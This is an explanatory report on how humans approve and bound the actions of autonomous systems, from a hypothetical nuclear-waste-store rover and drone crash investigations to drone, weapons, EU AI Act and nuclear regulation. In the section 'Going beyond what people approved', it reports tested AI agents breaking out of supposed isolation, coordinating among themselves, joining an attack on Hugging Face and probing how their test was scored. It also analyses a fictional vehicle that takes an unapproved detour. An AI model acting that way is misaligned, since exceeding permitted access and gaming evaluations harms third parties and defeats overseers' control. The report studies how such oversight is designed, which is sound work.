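Some actions can safely go ahead before anyone reviews them because a person can undo them afterwards. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can edit and delete files without asking, and the user reviews the result once at the end. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS requires the user's permission before the agent opens protected files. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tests with hidden harmful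 side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so the only protection left was the user's final review, which would do little for a user who accepts everything without looking.

Even with files, recovery often fails without such a system. Among the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks where the outcome was known, 40 per cent involved effects nobody could fully reverse, and only 31 per cent were easy to put right. Physical missions are usually harder to undo. The rover can back out of an aisle, but it cannot remove contamination its wheels have spread or recover the battery charge it used. No software can hold its movements in a separate area until the supervisor has seen them.

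Severity matters as well, because a temporary effect can be more serious than a permanent one. The table gives a starting point for deciding how much a single approval should cover.

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | Repeating a reading: a standing rule, with a look at the log afterwards | Using up a little of a chemical sample: an envelope with a fixed budget |
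| Serious harm | Blocking the loading door and holding up deliveries: review of the whole plan, with a way to stop the rover | Sending a technician in to fetch the rover: a separate decision at the time |

For minor actions that are easy to undo, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the person can cancel the action. This is management by exception, and it suits cases where a missed message does little harm. It would be a poor way to decide whether a drone should drop its only flotation device. If the machine may be out of contact when a serious and permanent choice arises, the approver has to decide before launch, and the envelope should forbid anything she has not specifically agreed to.

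The waste store could use several units of approval at once. The supervisor and the engineers might approve the envelope every three months, which would give them time to examine the limits properly. Each morning the supervisor would approve that day's plan, paying most attention to what had changed since the last patrol. Sending in the technician would always need a separate decision and his agreement. On the earlier invented figures, that would happen about five times a year, too rarely for her to start approving it out of habit.

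## What happens when the approved plan is wrong or the mission departs from it?

A patrol can go wrong even if the supervisor reviews the rover's limits every three months and reads its plan every morning. The rover may carry out a mistake in the plan, a sound plan may depend on something that is no longer true, or the rover may do something she never approved. Military drone crashes provide well-documented cases of the first two, because investigators published at least some of what they found.

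### A taxi speed of 155 knots

The Global Hawk is a large reconnaissance drone that follows a programmed route throughout its flight, including taxiing. On 6 December 1999, a test aircraft had trouble regulating the temperature of its electronics and returned early to Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to *Innovative Development* (Drezner and Leonard, 2002), a history of the test programme from the research institute RAND, heavy air traffic meant the aircraft had to use a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing. It landed without incident, but then accelerated and turned right, as it would have done after take-off, and ended up in the desert with its nose in the sand.

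The plan contained a taxi speed of 155 knots, or about 287 kilometres per hour, which the crew did not know about. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, traces this speed to the mission planning software. The software assigned 155 knots, the intended descent speed, whenever two consecutive waypoints differed in altitude by more than a set amount. Its developers had not expected two taxi waypoints to differ by that much.

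The accident board, quoted in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), said that writing and validating a plan for these missions took three to five weeks, and that the schedule allowed ten days for validation. Even so, nobody had validated the taxi commands for this contingency.

Drezner and Leonard blame the planning process and the workload rather than any one reviewer. The test staff were working on five or more mission plans at a time, using Air Force software that struggled with long flights that had hundreds of waypoints. Members of the squadron that did much of the planning said afterwards that they had expected the process to break down. The rover's supervisor could easily make the same omission, since she will spend most of her time on the usual route and least on a detour the rover rarely takes.

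The crew also had a second chance to catch the mistake. According to Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says*, the aircraft had come to a full stop and moved off only after a command to taxi. The people who gave the command were approving the move on the spot, with current information, but they didn't know how fast the aircraft would taxi. Williams recommends showing the intended speed to whoever gives the command.

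His earlier report calls the cause a software bug, while the later one says the software performed as designed. If the later report is right, testing the software against its specification would not have helped, because the specification was wrong. An independent check would have to start from what the aircraft can safely do. It might, for example, reject any taxi speed above 20 knots. The check would also need its own way of telling which waypoints are on the ground. If it used the same altitude rule as the planner, it would classify the taxiway as a descent and accept 155 knots.

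A check like this catches absurd values more easily than plausible but wrong ones. If the plan set a speed of 18 knots for a tight turn that called for 8, the check could miss the error and the aircraft could leave the taxiway.

### The missing airfields

Checking the values in a plan cannot reveal what the planners left out. In June 2018, an RQ-4, a later version of the Global Hawk, was flying from North Dakota to the Middle East when an oil line cracked. The engine shut down a little over 12 hours into the flight. The pilot glided towards the naval station at Rota, Spain, for almost an hour, then concluded that the aircraft would not make it and ditched it in the sea. The loss cost nearly $99 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the findings of the Air Force investigation in July 2020.

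Three airfields in Portugal were closer than Rota, but an RQ-4 can land itself only at an airfield whose waypoints planners have coded into its mission plan, which they do weeks before the flight. For administrative reasons, nobody had added the three airfields to the list that planners could use. The pilot could not land the aircraft manually because RQ-4 pilots do not learn to do so. The investigators listed the lack of divert airfields in the approved plan as a reason for the loss, although it did not cause the engine failure.

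This pilot had far more time to decide than most people do in an emergency. Asking for a new approval would have achieved nothing, because the plan gave the aircraft only one place to land.

Planners could find such gaps by going along the route and asking, at each point, where the aircraft would land if the engine stopped there. The rover's fallback, which is to return to the dock when its battery falls below 30 per cent, needs the same check. If the drive back from the far end of aisle 4 uses 12 per cent of the battery by the usual route but 35 per cent by the detour, the fallback works from everywhere in the store while the usual route is clear. If something blocks that route, a rover returning from the far end of aisle 4 would run out of power before reaching the dock.

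The investigators also thought that the unit had become overconfident after nearly flawless performance over 295,000 flight hours. An approver can infer from a good record that engines seldom fail, but can learn very little from it about whether the fallback would work, because hardly anyone has had to use it.

### When an assumption is false

The Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, crashed on 4 November 2000 because its software had the wrong altitude. Ground handling had damaged its antennas, so its radar altimeter read two feet when the helicopter was hovering at 500. When commanded to land, it descended two feet to 498, and the software registered a touchdown and shut off the engine, as it was designed to do after landing.

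Testing the plan's assumptions at launch will not catch every error. On the ground, an altimeter that reads two feet appears to be working. The fault would have shown only after take-off, when the altimeter's reading could be compared with a source that did not depend on the same antennas, such as air pressure. The rover has a similar problem with Friday's map. At the dock, it can compare the map with what its camera sees, but the camera cannot see into aisle 3. The rover has to repeat the test at the entrance to each aisle, and the plan has to specify what the rover does if the map is wrong.

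A plan can also depend on assumptions about what people elsewhere are doing. On 29 March 1999, eight months before the taxi accident, another Global Hawk was flying over the China Lake naval weapons station in California. Staff at Nellis Air Force Base, who were preparing for a later exercise and did not know it was in the air, tested the code that orders the aircraft to end its flight. According to Drezner and Leonard, the Global Hawk responded as designed, and the programme lost an aircraft and sensors worth an estimated $45 million.

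The Air Force's procedures for sharing radio frequencies had not accounted for a drone flying that high. Over flat ground, an aircraft at 60,000 feet can pick up transmitters roughly 550 kilometres away. A pilot on board might have questioned an order to destroy the aircraft, but nobody could disregard this one. An emergency stop is a safeguard because it lets the approver withdraw permission, but it also creates a new way to lose the machine. The approver should therefore know who else can send the signal and how the machine distinguishes a real signal from a test.

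### Approvals and commands that should have expired

The flight destroyed over China Lake was a repeat of one that the contractor had called off three days earlier. The incident report says that the contractor did not follow the notification procedures for the new date. Some participants told Drezner and Leonard that it did, and that the person at Edwards who normally coordinated frequencies was on leave. In both accounts, changing the date created work that was easy to miss. If approval lapses when the start is delayed, someone has to repeat every check that depends on the date before the mission can go ahead. The rover's request similarly requires a new decision after a delay of more than an hour.

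Single commands can also go out of date. Williams describes how a US Army crew lost two Shadow drones in one mission. The first was damaged on landing, and the crew sent a command to stop its engine, but its antenna was broken and it never received the command. The ground station kept waiting for a reply. When the crew then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, the second drone received the pending command, its engine stopped, and it crashed.

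Williams attributes this partly to the crew, who had skipped checklist items, and partly to a display that did not clearly show the waiting command. A more reliable remedy would be to address each command to one aircraft and have it expire after a short time. The second Shadow could then have ignored the command even if the crew had forgotten about it.

### Going beyond what people approved

In all these crashes, the aircraft followed its plan, its programming or a command. More recently, software agents have gone beyond what people approved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. The report found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged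 more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California has since alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards.

The people running the test had wrongly assumed that the agents could not work together. If nothing else keeps an agent within a test, an instruction to stay there also relies on an assumption, that the agent will follow it. An enforced limit works whatever the agent decides. In the laboratory campaign described earlier, a separate program refused any injection outside the approved limits. In the waste store, a controller could cut power to the wheels if the rover crossed into aisle 5. The controller should determine the rover's position independently, and the planner should not be able to change the controller's settings.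 Before the first patrol, the engineers should also try to drive the rover out of bounds, because an untested limit may not work.

*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that an organisation's own controls may determine what an agent can reach without determining the authority under which it acts. The controller can keep the rover in aisles 1 to 4, but it cannot check whether the supervisor was entitled to open aisle 4 this morning or whether the site manager had closed it for repairs. A software agent with a valid password raises the same problem, because the password opens the file whether or not anyone meant the agent to have access.

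Stopping at a limit can also do harm. A rover that loses power at the boundary may block the aisle or need a technician to fetch it, so it would be better for it to turn back a metre earlier and to keep the power cut for emergencies. An aircraft can seldom stop. A ground vehicle may be able to, but a wounded passenger might not survive the delay.

### A detour approved too late

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues describe such a passenger in a fictional scenario. Their chapter has the same main title as Devitt's paper, *Meaningful Human Command*, but bases the idea on mission command, the military practice of giving subordinates a purpose and limits and letting them choose the method. In the scenario, an unconscious soldier needs surgery and the threat of missiles rules out a helicopter, so the commander decides to send him to a field hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle.

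The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly under trees. Its orders are to put concealment ahead of speed and to report at once if the risk of detection rises above normal limits. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It repeats the orders back before leaving.

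On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, a change it is allowed to make without approval. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message fails because there is no radio contact. It sends another saying it is taking the detour immediately. The commander receives word partway through the detour and replies, "Detour approved".

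Hepworth and colleagues see this as mission command working well, since a human subordinate would be expected to show the same initiative. One can also defend the vehicle on the wording of the order. The commander asked for a notification and a recommendation and never told the vehicle to wait for an answer, so on a literal reading it did as much as it could. But Hepworth and colleagues describe the detour as outside the approved envelope and originally unapproved, so they evidently take the order to require permission.

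Another defence is that the detour served the purpose the commander had already approved, which was to save the soldier's life while keeping him hidden and avoiding delay. But so broad a purpose could justify almost any detour, and the commander had set the 5 per cent limit to be involved in the longer ones. If the purpose overrides the limit whenever the radio fails, the limit applies only when the commander is there to enforce it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes instead that, in military missions, losing contact should never widen what a machine may do.

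The commander's reply gives the vehicle permission to continue, but it cannot authorize the part of the detour already driven. By then, turning back might have taken longer than going on, so someone who would have refused the detour at the fallen tree, perhaps because of a report of enemy troops nearby, could still sensibly approve the second half. The vehicle's designers can still learn from the reply that the commander was content with the result.

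None of this was informed consent, because only the soldier could have consented to the risk to his own body, and he was unconscious. The commander had authority over the mission, and the soldier's urgent need for surgery justified putting him in the vehicle.

The vehicle may still have made the right choice, since waiting at the tree could have killed him. The order lacked an instruction for this case, such as "If you cannot reach me within a minute, take any detour of up to 10 per cent that keeps the risk of detection moderate." With that sentence, the commander would have approved the 7 per cent detour in advance, but would also have had to decide then how much delay to accept without being asked.

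The scenario can illustrate the problem, but it cannot show that machines should relax their limits when they lose contact, because Hepworth and colleagues wrote it so that the soldier remained stable and the commander agreed. If the detour had led into an ambush, the vehicle's same reasoning would look like disobedience.

### Writing a re-approval trigger

Wang and colleagues say in their review of space robots that a system's design must specify who can approve and cancel actions and what the robot may do if help comes too late. The commander's order did not cover late help. A re-approval trigger, the condition that requires a system to ask again, must always specify what the system may do in that case. It should also state whether the system must wait for permission or only report what it is doing.

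A commander who cares about when the soldier reaches surgery should base the limit on predicted arrival time, which includes every delay. The 5 per cent limit in the scenario applied only to changes of route, so it did not count time lost by slowing down. If the 7 per cent did not include that earlier delay, the whole journey became 9 to 10 per cent longer. Two detours of 4 per cent each might never have triggered a message, though together they would have added 8 per cent.

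The system also has to send its request while it can still receive an answer. Suppose the rover has a signal at the entrance to each aisle but not inside. If it waits until it meets a box at the far end of aisle 3, it cannot ask whether to go on through aisle 5. It could instead ask at the entrance whether it may leave through aisle 5 if the far end is blocked. With a map of radio coverage, the vehicle carrying the soldier might also have asked about likely detours before it entered the dead zone.

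When nobody answers, the right fallback depends on the consequences of each option. A rover on an ordinary patrol loses only a few readings by returning to the dock, so it can treat silence as refusal. For the soldier's vehicle, waiting, turning back and going on could each lead to his death, so the commander has to choose among them before it leaves.

### When should a robot decide that it needs help?

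Triggers cover only the events that somebody thought to list. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes KnowNo, a method that helps robots that use a language model to choose their next action recognise other situations in which they should ask. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot should ask which one the person means.

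The language model first writes a short list of possible actions, and the software adds "none of these". The model then gives each option a probability. KnowNo keeps every option above a threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose. Applied to the rover at a blocked aisle, with a threshold of 0.18, the method might work like this (all figures are invented):

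| Option | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Take the marked detour | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Wait two minutes | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Return to the dock | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| None of these | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Result | Two options left, so the rover asks | One option left, so it takes the detour |

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose the engineers collect 99 earlier situations and record the right action for each. They look up the probability the model gave to the right action in each case and sort the 99 numbers from highest to lowest. To keep the right action on the list at least 90 per cent of the time, they set the threshold at the ninetieth number, here 0.18. If the next situation is of the same kind as the earlier ones, the probability the model gives to its right action is equally likely to fall anywhere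 in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the top 90, which puts the right action above the threshold.

This guarantee holds only if the new situation comes from the same mix of situations as the 99. If the engineers collected them all on mornings without a delivery, the guarantee does not cover the morning after a delivery. The model also needs an adequate description of the scene, because it cannot account for a cleaner whom the description leaves out. The action it chooses has to work when the robot tries it, and the person has to answer correctly. If the rover asks for help in 30 per cent of cases and the supervisor chooses wrongly in one tenth of those, the guaranteed 90 per cent could drop to about 87.

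The 90 per cent is also an average, like the patrol's success rate. Results could be much worse on the mornings after a delivery, so the supervisor would need a separate figure for those mornings.

A guarantee for each decision is not enough for a mission with many decisions, because the chance of a mistake grows with each one, as it does over the rover's ten legs. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, using the lowest probability that the model gave to the right action at any step. This lowers the threshold, so more options stay on the list and the robot asks for help more often. A poor model can satisfy the guarantee by asking almost every time, but the supervisor would then have to approve almost every leg.

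KnowNo also differs from a re-approval trigger. Under KnowNo, a robot asks for help when it is unsure which action is right, but it can be sure of an action that nobody has authorised. At the fallen tree, the vehicle might have given the detour a probability of 0.98 and so had no reason to ask, even though the detour would have taken it over the commander's limit. The rover therefore needs to check every action against its limits first, and use KnowNo only to choose among the actions the supervisor has allowed.

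## Which rules require human approval, and of what?

Before the supervisor can set limits for the rover, her employer needs the legal right to operate it. Regulators usually approve a machine's design, the organisation that operates it or a whole class of operations, and leave approval of individual missions to someone else. A few rules require permission for each flight or a second check of each decision.

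### Drones in Europe

The European Union's rules for civil drones come closest to requiring approval of a single mission. Regulation 2019/947 sorts flights by risk. Flying a light drone within the pilot's sight and away from crowds usually needs no permission, while carrying passengers requires certification of both the aircraft and the operator. Most flights beyond the pilot's sight fall in between, in the "specific" category, where the operator normally needs an operational authorisation from the national aviation authority.

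The application is based on a risk assessment, usually the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which an international group of aviation authorities developed. The operator describes the flights, then estimates the chance of meeting another aircraft and the danger to people on the ground, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below. The method combines these estimates into one of six levels. At a low level, the operator's own declaration may be enough to show that the crew have the right training, but at a high level an independent body has to check.

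An authorisation can cover a single operation, or several that it specifies by time, place or both. A river rescue service could get permission for one search tonight or for a year of searches along the same stretch. In the second case, the authority approves limits for the searches but never sees the plan for a particular evening. The remote pilot must check before each flight that conditions fit the authorised limits, and must break off the flight if it endangers people or other aircraft. An operator that has proved it can assess risks well may obtain a certificate that lets it authorise its own operations.

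The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. It does not ban such flights in the specific category, but the operator's procedures must assign the duties a pilot would otherwise have. The remote pilot can therefore normally stop a flight, but the authority can accept other safeguards instead.

A second regulation, 2021/664, does require permission for every flight, but only in airspace that a country has designated as U-space, for managed drone traffic. The operator's request gives the route and its timing, how long the drone can stay in the air, and what it will do if the control link fails. A certified service provider checks that the request is complete and that the route does not conflict with another authorised flight or an airspace restriction. The provider's reply states how far the drone may deviate from the plan. The operator must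 have the provider activate the permission before take-off, and needs a new one if the drone cannot stay within that limit. The provider can also change or withdraw the permission, for example if a rescue helicopter needs the airspace.

This approval covers one mission and has its own condition for re-approval. But the regulation requires permission from a provider, not specifically from a person, so software can do the checking. The check is also narrow. It would reject two drones on crossing routes, but it wouldn't reject a drone because its camera was broken or its mission was pointless.

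### The unfinished American rule

In the United States, a drone generally has to stay within its pilot's sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes an exception. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a proposed rule called Part 108 that would replace these case-by-case exceptions with general standards for safety, performance and operators. The FAA would approve the area in which an operator flies, based on its boundaries and the expected number of flights a day, without reviewing each delivery. The operator would name a supervisor responsible for safety and have flight coordinators monitor the drones and step in when necessary.

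The FAA's Part 108 rule was still not final in early December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives the legal deadline as 7 December and notes that a White House office had been reviewing the text since 10 July. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, a senior transport official says the final rule will closely follow what the public has already seen.

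One proposed provision would often require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to give way to a drone, except when the aircraft is taking off or landing, or over the most crowded areas. The pilot of an old light aircraft, for example, might have to give way to a drone on a mission she had no part in and had not heard about. The government asked for public comments on the proposal and reopened the question of right of way in January, but nobody would ask her about individual drone flights.

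### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09 sets the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. It dates from November 2012 and was last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires such weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. Its first edition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". If every engagement needed approval, no weapon that fits this definition could meet the requirement, and the directive would amount to a ban. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) said that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. In a 2018 paper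 for United Nations talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every situation. For example, a ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to stop a missile, so its commander exercises judgment mainly in deciding when to switch it on.

The approval the directive requires concerns the weapon. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The 2023 edition includes a full-page flowchart that takes officials through the decision, but the revision added no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Once the military has a weapon, those who authorise or direct its use, or operate it, must do so "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*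 (Garamone, 2023).

The directive also limits what a weapon may do after activation. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. These limits work much like an approval envelope. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that people must be able to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. But they can intervene only while there is a radio link, so a weapon out of contact has to detect on its own when it should stop.

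The Pentagon's other guidance on responsible AI has less force because its six principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, of officials working on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, so it does not establish how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

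### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. The memorandum calls for systems that respect the chain of command, and it holds commanders accountable, but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

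Part of the difficulty is that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, as Just Security complained in July. The distinction matters for approval because a person chooses the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an operator-supervised weapon can select its own while someone watches.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. A future secretary could not then simply delete the phrase, but it would be as flexible in law as it is in the directive.

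A much more specific rule, in a draft text under discussion at the United Nations, would have required a human to verify a target chosen by AI before a strike, which is close to approval of each engagement. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the two countries had this requirement removed.

American targeting doctrine may be moving the same way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a version approved in April 2026 and seen by Bloomberg. It covers future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be accurate, since the official was describing present practice. But the directive does not guarantee that a human will always be in the loop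 for those decisions.

The Pentagon does require human approval in software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under guidance in force since 8 September 2026, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical software. A programmer can take a day over such a change, much longer than the few seconds a gunner may have to make a decision.

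Other rules make it harder to refuse approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on fielding defences against drones. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Delay can lead to deaths when drones are attacking a base, but an official with doubts and little time may find it easier to approve a request than to explain a rejection. The memo covers approval for fielding these systems and doesn't change the rules on using them.

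### Can a commander approve a programme of behaviour?

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey argues for approving a weapon's behaviour beforehand when a commander cannot approve each attack. In his view, the war in Ukraine has effectively ended the requirement for a human to approve every lethal engagement. Such approval requires a radio link, time to decide and an operator's attention, but jamming often cuts the link and there are more targets than operators can properly review. He also says that someone who approves a machine's targets within seconds is not exercising judgment.

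Carey would have commanders make two decisions in advance. First, they choose a program that sets which types of target the weapon may attack, which rules it applies and how much it may decide alone. Commanders of warships with the Aegis air-defence system already choose among prepared programs for different threats and do not approve every interception. Second, they divide a map of the area into cells, classify the risk in each, and set the maximum autonomy allowed there for a limited time.

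A drone might be allowed to attack vehicles in an empty cell of the map between two and four o'clock. In a cell with a hospital, it would need a higher safety rating or direct human control. The drone carries the map and a clock, so it can change its behaviour at a boundary without a radio message. When the period ends, it switches to its most restrictive mode.

This gives the commander a decision that a person can make carefully, and it leaves a record of who made it. But the map can go out of date, like the rover's map from Friday. A family may walk into an empty cell ten minutes after the commander has classified it. Shorter periods would reduce that risk but require more decisions. With 40 cells and two-hour periods, the commander and staff would make 480 decisions a day. With half-hour periods they would make 1,920, or one every 45 seconds, which would bring back the overload that Carey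 wants to avoid. He expects AI eventually to draft these maps while people keep the decision, but anyone who approves a machine's classification of a cell every 45 seconds is in much the same position as the operator who approves its targets.

Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli objects that the directive requires human judgment but provides no mechanism to ensure it. He proposes a control outside the AI system that would let the system move and collect data freely but hold any strike that risks irreversible harm, such as one near protected civilian infrastructure, until a person authorises it. If no authorisation arrived in time, the system would abort.

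Oktenli and Carey could agree about the empty cell, but they differ over the cell with the hospital. Carey would let a highly rated weapon choose targets there by itself, while Oktenli would require a person's permission. Under Oktenli's rule, an enemy could prevent a strike by jamming the link, which is a real military disadvantage. But Carey's rule relies on the weapon's rating and the commander's map where a mistake would do most harm. Oktenli's rule seems better for a planned attack near a hospital. It would be a poor rule for the hospital's own missile defences, which have to fire before anyone can give permission.

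Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Losing the Loop* that, at high levels of autonomy, human authority shifts to the earlier design and authorisation of the system, and people no longer deliberate at the moment of action. They propose compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation to preserve some of that deliberation. None of these three proposals is accompanied by a trial, so it is unknown whether commanders would classify cells accurately or use the checkpoints well.

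### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Article 14 requires civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for problems, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. The overseer must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

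Article 14 does not generally require the overseer to approve a task before it starts. A system can act first, provided somebody can supervise and stop it. The article also requires only that the overseer be enabled to understand the system, so she may still fail to understand it. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most people trusted the currency plan even though a tutorial had explained the rule that made it fail.

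The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a station's cameras against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The second check adds little if the same blurred photograph misleads both people, so it helps most when the second person has other evidence.

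These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and a year later for AI in certain regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act largely leaves the software that flies a civil drone to aviation law, so Article 14 will not apply to it directly even after those dates.

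### Nuclear sites in the United Kingdom

If the waste store were on a licensed British nuclear site, the Office for Nuclear Regulation would oversee it. The company that holds the licence must make a safety case, a documented argument that the site's activities are safe enough. The company must also reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means until any further reduction would take money or effort grossly out of proportion to its benefit. The regulator can require the company to get its consent before starting some activities, and can order an operation to shut down. It does not approve each morning's patrol, so the supervisor would do that under the company's procedures. The standard licence conditions require suitably qualified and experienced people to control and supervise operations that may affect safety.

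The regulator has also helped to write principles for autonomous systems in hazardous places. Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022), three of the academics involved, summarise them in *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* They recommend that designers define the system's missions clearly and make each requirement traceable through the design and into the finished machine. For the rover, an inspector should be able to follow the one-metre rule from the written requirement to the software and then to the test that confirmed it.

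Under the principles, high-level decisions, such as choosing the next waypoint, should be the most transparent. Fisher and colleagues consider strong verification essential for these decisions, but accept that classifying images may need other methods. Designers should also plan for people who behave unexpectedly. They should look for ethical hazards, such as a loss of privacy, at the start, because these hazards are hard to remove later. The principles supplement existing standards and are not law. Fisher and colleagues call on policymakers to set enforceable minimum standards.

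The principles call for transparency because these systems may make decisions without human approval. They therefore give most of the work to engineers, who do it months before the supervisor sees a plan. That is sensible for the one-metre rule, which is the same every day, but she can't learn from that work whether Monday's delivery is still in aisle 3.

A proposal from the company Wybe Labs would add a permission between the safety case and the daily plan. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, argue that showing a robot can do a task does not establish that it is allowed to do so at a particular site. Each permission would cover one robot, one type of task and one site, with a named person responsible. To move from provisional to full permission at a medium level of autonomy, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours at the site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. A minor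 injury or a near miss would automatically suspend the permission, and an injury that needed treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, would revoke it.

At 75 minutes each, the rover would need 320 patrols, or about 15 months at one patrol per working day. It would be allowed only one intervention in that time, and even that record would be compatible with a true rate more than five times the limit. Eide and Holt say that the thresholds are proposals and have not been empirically validated. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Wybe Labs has an interest in the framework's adoption because it developed two of the three parts.

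### What none of the rules checks

Although the rules cover different subjects, nearly all of them set limits in advance, leave some choices to the machine or its operator, and provide a way to stop the machine. They differ in how close the approval comes to the mission.

| Rule | What needs approval | Who decides | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU operational authorisation | One operation or a defined set | Aviation authority, or a certified operator for itself | The remote pilot, except in autonomous operations |
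| EU U-space authorisation | Each flight | A service provider, possibly by software | The provider can withdraw permission |
| US Part 108, as proposed | The operator and its flying area | The FAA | The operator's flight coordinators |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Certain weapons, before development and fielding | Senior officials | Operators, while they have a link |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Biometric matches, before anyone acts on them | Two competent people | The overseer |
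| UK nuclear licensing | The safety case, and some activities | The licence holder, and the regulator where it requires consent | The licence holder or the regulator |

Several of these regimes also require training or experience. European remote pilots need qualifications that suit the operation, the directive calls for trained operators, and British nuclear sites must use experienced staff. These requirements help ensure that a person is generally able to do the job, but not that they have understood the plan for a particular mission. Even an experienced supervisor may not notice that a plan uses an outdated map.

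None of the rules requires evidence of that. A regulator could ask for some without adding much work, for instance by having the supervisor predict what the rover will do if aisle 3 is blocked and keeping her answer with the approval. Under the Pentagon's counter-drone memo, an official who refuses a request must already provide a signed explanation, and a similar rule could apply to an official who approves a mission.

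## Who is accountable once a mission has been approved?

A signed explanation from the approver would matter most after an accident. Suppose the supervisor approves Tuesday's patrol, and the rover catches a wheel on a pallet that Monday's delivery left in aisle 3. The technician who goes in to free it receives a higher radiation dose than anyone had told him to expect. The supervisor's name on the form doesn't settle who was responsible, though the site manager may be tempted to end the inquiry there. Being responsible can mean having caused the harm, deserving blame, having to pay or having to explain, and her signature counts differently in each case.

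### What the signature settles

The supervisor was one cause of the accident, because the rover would have stayed at the dock without her approval. Her signature is good evidence of her role, but the driver who left the pallet and whoever should have updated the map were also causes.

The approver deserves moral blame only if she did something wrong that she could have avoided, and her signature alone doesn't show whether she did. She is probably to blame if she remembered the delivery and signed anyway, but probably not if she was on holiday on Monday and had no way of finding out about it.

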